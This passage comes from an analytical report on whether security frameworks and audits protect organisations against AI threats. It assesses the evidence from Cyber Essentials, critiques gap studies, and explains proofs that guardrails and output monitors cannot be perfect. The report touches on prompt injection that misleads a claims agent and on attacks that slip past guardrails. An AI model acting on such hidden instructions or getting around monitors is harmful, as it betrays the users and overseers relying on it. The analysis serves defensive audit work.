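METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redaction rights. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it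 relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Published assessments do not always need heavy redaction either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The six companies' auditors should ask for at least METR's right to disclose redactions. Security auditors will also need to keep unfixed weaknesses out of public reports. The board committee could receive the full report, and the public could receive a shorter one with the scope, criteria, period and main conclusions. The insurer could ask for more detail under a confidentiality agreement, much as it would for a SOC 2 report.

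## Evidence on whether framework-based checks improve security

The insurer could follow the CSF, pass its audit and still lose customers' files to a hidden instruction that nobody had tested for. The case for framework-based checks depends on three claims: organisations use the frameworks, the frameworks cover AI threats, and organisations suffer fewer or smaller incidents after a check. The figures on use are decent. The studies of coverage are weaker than their percentages suggest, and the evidence on incidents comes from conventional attacks.

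### Use and confidence

Some of the best figures on how many organisations use framework-based checks come from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme based on five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, organisations assess themselves and a certification body verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of systems. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

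Pye Tait Consulting produced the *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) for the government department that promotes the scheme. The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the organisations that had never held one, 72% used no other security scheme or standard. The holders' most common main reason for first getting a certificate was that government contracts required it (35%).

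Surveys on AI mostly record what people think of their own preparations. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud* reports a late 2025 survey of 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America, conducted with AuditBoard, a company that sells audit software. Of these leaders, 85% saw AI-enabled fraud as a moderate or high risk to their organisation, although most of them chose "moderate". Only 36% considered their audit function moderately or very prepared to detect it, while 62% considered it minimally prepared or unprepared.

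The most common obstacles were a lack of suitable tools (57%) and a lack of skilled staff (55%). The survey's sponsor sells tools and so benefits from the first finding, but the second is plausible because few auditors have been trained to attack a language model. The survey asked only about fraud, and an audit team that can recognise a fake invoice may not know how to test a claims agent for prompt injection.

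Self-assessments measure confidence, which can be a poor guide to readiness. Pye Tait found that organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their security as certificate holders, and suspected overconfidence. Some holders said that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. Holders were also more worried about a successful attack, at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for organisations without a certificate. Similarly, the audit leaders who knew most about AI-enabled fraud rated the risk highest. A third of the audit leaders did not know whether anyone had tried such fraud on their organisation. A department that reports little concern may therefore be well defended or badly informed.

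The July 2026 AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues is also pessimistic, describing a widening gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it. The experts behind it ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. This is informed opinion, not a measurement of how many organisations are ready.

### How studies count gaps in AI standards

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) concludes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The paper also examines ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, and a toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. It does not examine the CSF.

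Five researchers read the three documents line by line and flagged any passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. One example is the phrase "acceptable limits", which the NIST framework leaves undefined. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three accepted. The final list had 136 concerns.

Each concern received a probability from 1 to 5 and an impact from 1 to 4, which together determined whether its risk was low, medium, high or extremely high. Madhavan and colleagues then calculated what they call the compliance-security gap:

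gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

The gap is the percentage of complaints about the document that the raters considered serious. Because the denominator counts complaints rather than known attacks, the gap doesn't measure the share of risks that the framework fails to address. A document with a single complaint, rated high, would have a gap of 100%, while one with 50 serious complaints and 100 minor ones would have a gap of 33% and look much better.

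The published percentages also do not match the published counts:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

On the counts, the three documents are almost equal. The discussion section of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

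Another of the study's measures divides the total risk among the causes of the concerns, such as vague wording, and then averages the shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, their average depends only on the number of causes and doesn't measure security. NIST and the ICO have four causes each and score 0.25, while ALTAI has three and scores 0.33.

The individual complaints are more useful than the percentages. For example, an auditor cannot test "acceptable limits" until somebody defines them. The researchers also agreed closely on which passages to flag. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the three documents have other purposes and that the problem is that organisations use them as security guides.

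Other researchers compare frameworks with a list of threats or safeguards. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* estimates how well SP 800-53, NIST's general control catalogue, covers the 243 control objectives in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Average coverage is 74.4%, and only two objectives are weakly covered. This suggests that a general catalogue already contains many of the controls an AI system needs, but the weightings are expert judgements and the analysis measures coverage against another framework.

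The results are worse for newer technology. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to tools. For one threat, in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has approved it, the paper rates coverage by the AI Risk Management Framework as "None" and by OWASP's list for language-model applications as "Partial". *From Models to Services* (2026) studies models that customers reach over the internet. It reports that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 address nearly all the relevant security goals only at the level of the management system.

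A framework may also include a threat that has no good defence. *From Models to Services* found that several threat lists include the abuse of a model's computing resources, but that none of the defences it catalogued dealt with this.

The threat lists also have gaps. Chang and colleagues point out that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue relies on documented attacks, so it will tend to lag behind inventive attackers. A framework that covers every entry in such a catalogue could therefore still miss new attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes several attacks that were missing from ATLAS, including methods for stealing prompts.

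All these studies compare documents. They do not show whether an organisation that follows a framework withstands more attacks than one that doesn't.

### Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

Insurance claims are more direct evidence on that question. Pye Tait cites 2022 data from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. When the evaluation came out, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. The two figures may cover different periods or rely on different ways of counting claims.

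An 80% reduction would be an excellent result for five basic controls, but part of it probably reflects which organisations seek certification. Suppose that careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 each year and careless firms make 18, whether or not they have a certificate. If only careful firms get certified, and the uncertified group is half careful and half careless, the rates are:

- certified: 2 per 1,000
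- uncertified: (2 + 18) ÷ 2 = 10 per 1,000.

If the firms that sought certification were already more secure, they could make 80% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. The real situation is unlikely to be this extreme, but Pye Tait found signs of the same problem. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls anyway, and Pye Tait notes that they may have been more inclined towards security from the start.

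Even if the controls caused the whole reduction, the 80% figure would not show how much the check added, because it does not separate the basic certificate from Cyber Essentials Plus. It would be better evidence for assurance if independently tested firms made far fewer claims than similar firms that had only assessed themselves.

However, Pye Tait cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. Without the controls, none were mitigated. Removing these vulnerabilities likely reduces incidents to some extent, although not every vulnerability leads to an incident and the study is more than ten years old.

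The evidence on suppliers is weaker. The minister also said that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait asked 315 certificate holders whether they had noticed such a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk. Only 8% said they had, 35% said they had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

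Vendors report even larger effects. Adam's *Quantifying ROI* describes a study for the security company Sophos in which the average insurance claim was 97.5% lower at organisations with managed detection and response, where an outside team watches for attacks and acts on them, than at those with only security software on their devices. Sophos sells this service. Its customers may also have more money, better backups and more experienced staff than the comparison group, so the service may explain less of the difference than the figure suggests.

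None of these outcome studies counts AI incidents separately. Most businesses had no AI agents in 2022, so the Cyber Essentials data cannot show whether certification protects against prompt injection or an agent that deletes the wrong records.

Newer claims data may not show whether framework-based checks improve security either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI threats by whether insurance products explicitly cover them, exclude them or do not mention them. If a policy excludes harm caused by an AI agent, the insured company has little reason to report it to its insurer. If the policy does not mention AI, the insurer may record the loss as an ordinary data breach. Claims could therefore fall because insurers had narrowed their cover, even if security had not improved.

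Insurers of AI agents could eventually produce better data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes AIUC-1, an AI insurance company's standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents in businesses. If insurers recorded each customer's test results, permissions and incidents, researchers could compare similar firms. A stronger study would offer independent assessments to a random half of a group of firms and compare the number of incidents in the two halves.

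### The case against an annual audit

Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and organisations often commission other security checks at similar intervals, which was never ideal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the software company SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations throughout the period when attackers had compromised its software build system. The attestations were evidence that SolarWinds managed security systematically, but customers could easily have read them as proof that its software was safe.

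The trade publication The Hacker News (2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because organisations can implement every control in their frameworks, pass their audits and still be exposed to a whole category of threats. Its example is Ultralytics, an AI software library. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into it after the code review but before publication, so users installed the code from the official source. The example supports the point about audits better than the point about AI, since the SolarWinds attackers had already used much the same route.

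A better reason to treat AI differently is that AI systems change often. A supplier may replace a model every few months, and even a model that stays the same faces new attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) reports that NIST regards monitoring after deployment as a major challenge, partly because AI systems' behaviour drifts and there are few standards for tracking it.

Suppose an update to the insurer's claims agent introduces a weakness on a random day, and the insurer has a test that would find it. The weakness goes undetected for an average of six months if the insurer runs the test once a year, but only three and a half days if it runs the test weekly. This is a strong argument for frequent tests, as long as they include new attacks.

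### What NIST's June 2026 proof shows

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updates. The proof, by Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the agency's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to the announcement, it shows that some prompt will always be able to get past whatever guardrails a developer sets up, but the proof establishes a narrower result than that.

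Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given set of rules. The proof concerns a checker, an algorithm that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. It works as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
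2. Choose a large number *n*, such as a million. Only finitely many computer programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts are therefore so complex that every program that outputs them is longer than *n* bits.
3. Write a program that searches for a forbidden prompt *x* and a proof that *x* is this complex. As soon as the checker confirms a proof, the program outputs *x* and stops.
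4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits for a million.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*. But the checker would just have confirmed that no such program exists.

The search can therefore never succeed. Forbidden prompts of this complexity exist, but the checker cannot confirm this for any of them. In the paper's notation, for any checker *C* there is a true statement *T* such that *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every proof *p*.

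The statement *T* in this proof concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether a guardrail would block the prompt. A filter can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. For example, a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would also make the system useless, and the theorem would still hold. The broader conclusion that some prompt will always get through therefore needs a further argument.

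Vassilev also adapts the argument to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list could in principle mark each one as allowed or forbidden, but nobody could compile it in practice. Vassilev notes that an organisation cannot test every text that fits into a modern model. This is a good reason to continue testing, and it does not depend on Gödel's results.

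The proof does not include a method for finding a successful attack, an estimate of how often attacks succeed, or guidance on how often an organisation should test.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a result that an auditor can use more directly. They consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs, blocking every forbidden one and allowing every permitted one. If the model can produce any text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks the policy.

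Software can decide whether an output breaks the policy "do not output any of these 500 account numbers" by comparing the text with the list. No algorithm can do this for every output under the policy "do not output a program that would ever delete a file", because it would have to predict what every possible program will do. Any guard for such an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and if it blocks all forbidden outputs, it must also block infinitely many permitted ones. However, this theorem does not imply a minimum error rate in ordinary use, so an imperfect guard may still be very accurate.

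Amer and colleagues also consider monitors that check each action before it happens and can block it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids. For example, the insurer's payment system can refuse every payment to an account that is not in the claim, even though the insurer cannot reliably detect every email that might mislead its agent. An auditor can test this payment rule with much more confidence than a filter for hostile language, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

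Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the assumed attacker for rules that depend on meaning, such as "never give harmful advice". Such a specification would be a far better audit criterion than a promise that the system will never fail.

### Continuous monitoring and the auditor

The attack tests support continuous monitoring more strongly than the proof does, because attackers who adapted kept finding new ways through. NIST's practical advice is still sound. Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, developers update guardrails against what they find, and organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Since nobody can rule out new attacks, the aim is to make them require more resources than attackers have.

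Continuous monitoring still needs an independent audit to check that it works. At the insurer, the security office could run attack tests every week and whenever the model changes. An auditor who arrived in October could ask for every result from April to September, look for missing weeks, and examine what staff did when the agent failed. The auditor could also introduce a harmless new attack to see whether anyone noticed. The conclusion would then cover six months of practice rather than the state of the agent on one day.

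An all-green dashboard can mislead a board as easily as an old certificate can. It shows only what somebody chose to measure, and it omits any system missing from the inventory.

### Basic controls against attacks made with AI

Ordinary checks are still worth doing despite the lack of AI outcome studies. Attackers who use AI still need a way in, and it is often a familiar one. In GAO's case from February 2026, the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication protects against a stolen password equally well whether a person or an AI agent enters it, and unlike a language filter, it does not have to interpret meaning.

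The Internal Audit Foundation's survey describes one organisation that received AI-assisted phishing attempts and fraudulent submissions through a web form. Fraudulent submissions fell after its IT department added a check that a human was filling in the form. This is an anecdote without figures, and AI agents may learn to pass such checks, but the remedy was cheap and did not require a new framework.

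The basic controls in Cyber Essentials are designed for common attacks, and Pye Tait says that they do not address advanced, targeted ones. AI is making that distinction less useful, because attackers with little skill can now attempt things that once required a specialist team. AI also gives organisations less time to fix weaknesses. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts in England, told Pye Tait that it now installs security patches within 14 days of their release. That is good practice by the standards of 2024, but if an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness within hours, it could attack long before the patch is installed.

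Basic controls also do little against an agent that misuses access it already has. But an organisation with limited money should usually start with multi-factor authentication, patches and backups, then restrict what its agents can do. If its administrators still log in with only a password, it should fix that before buying a sophisticated prompt filter.
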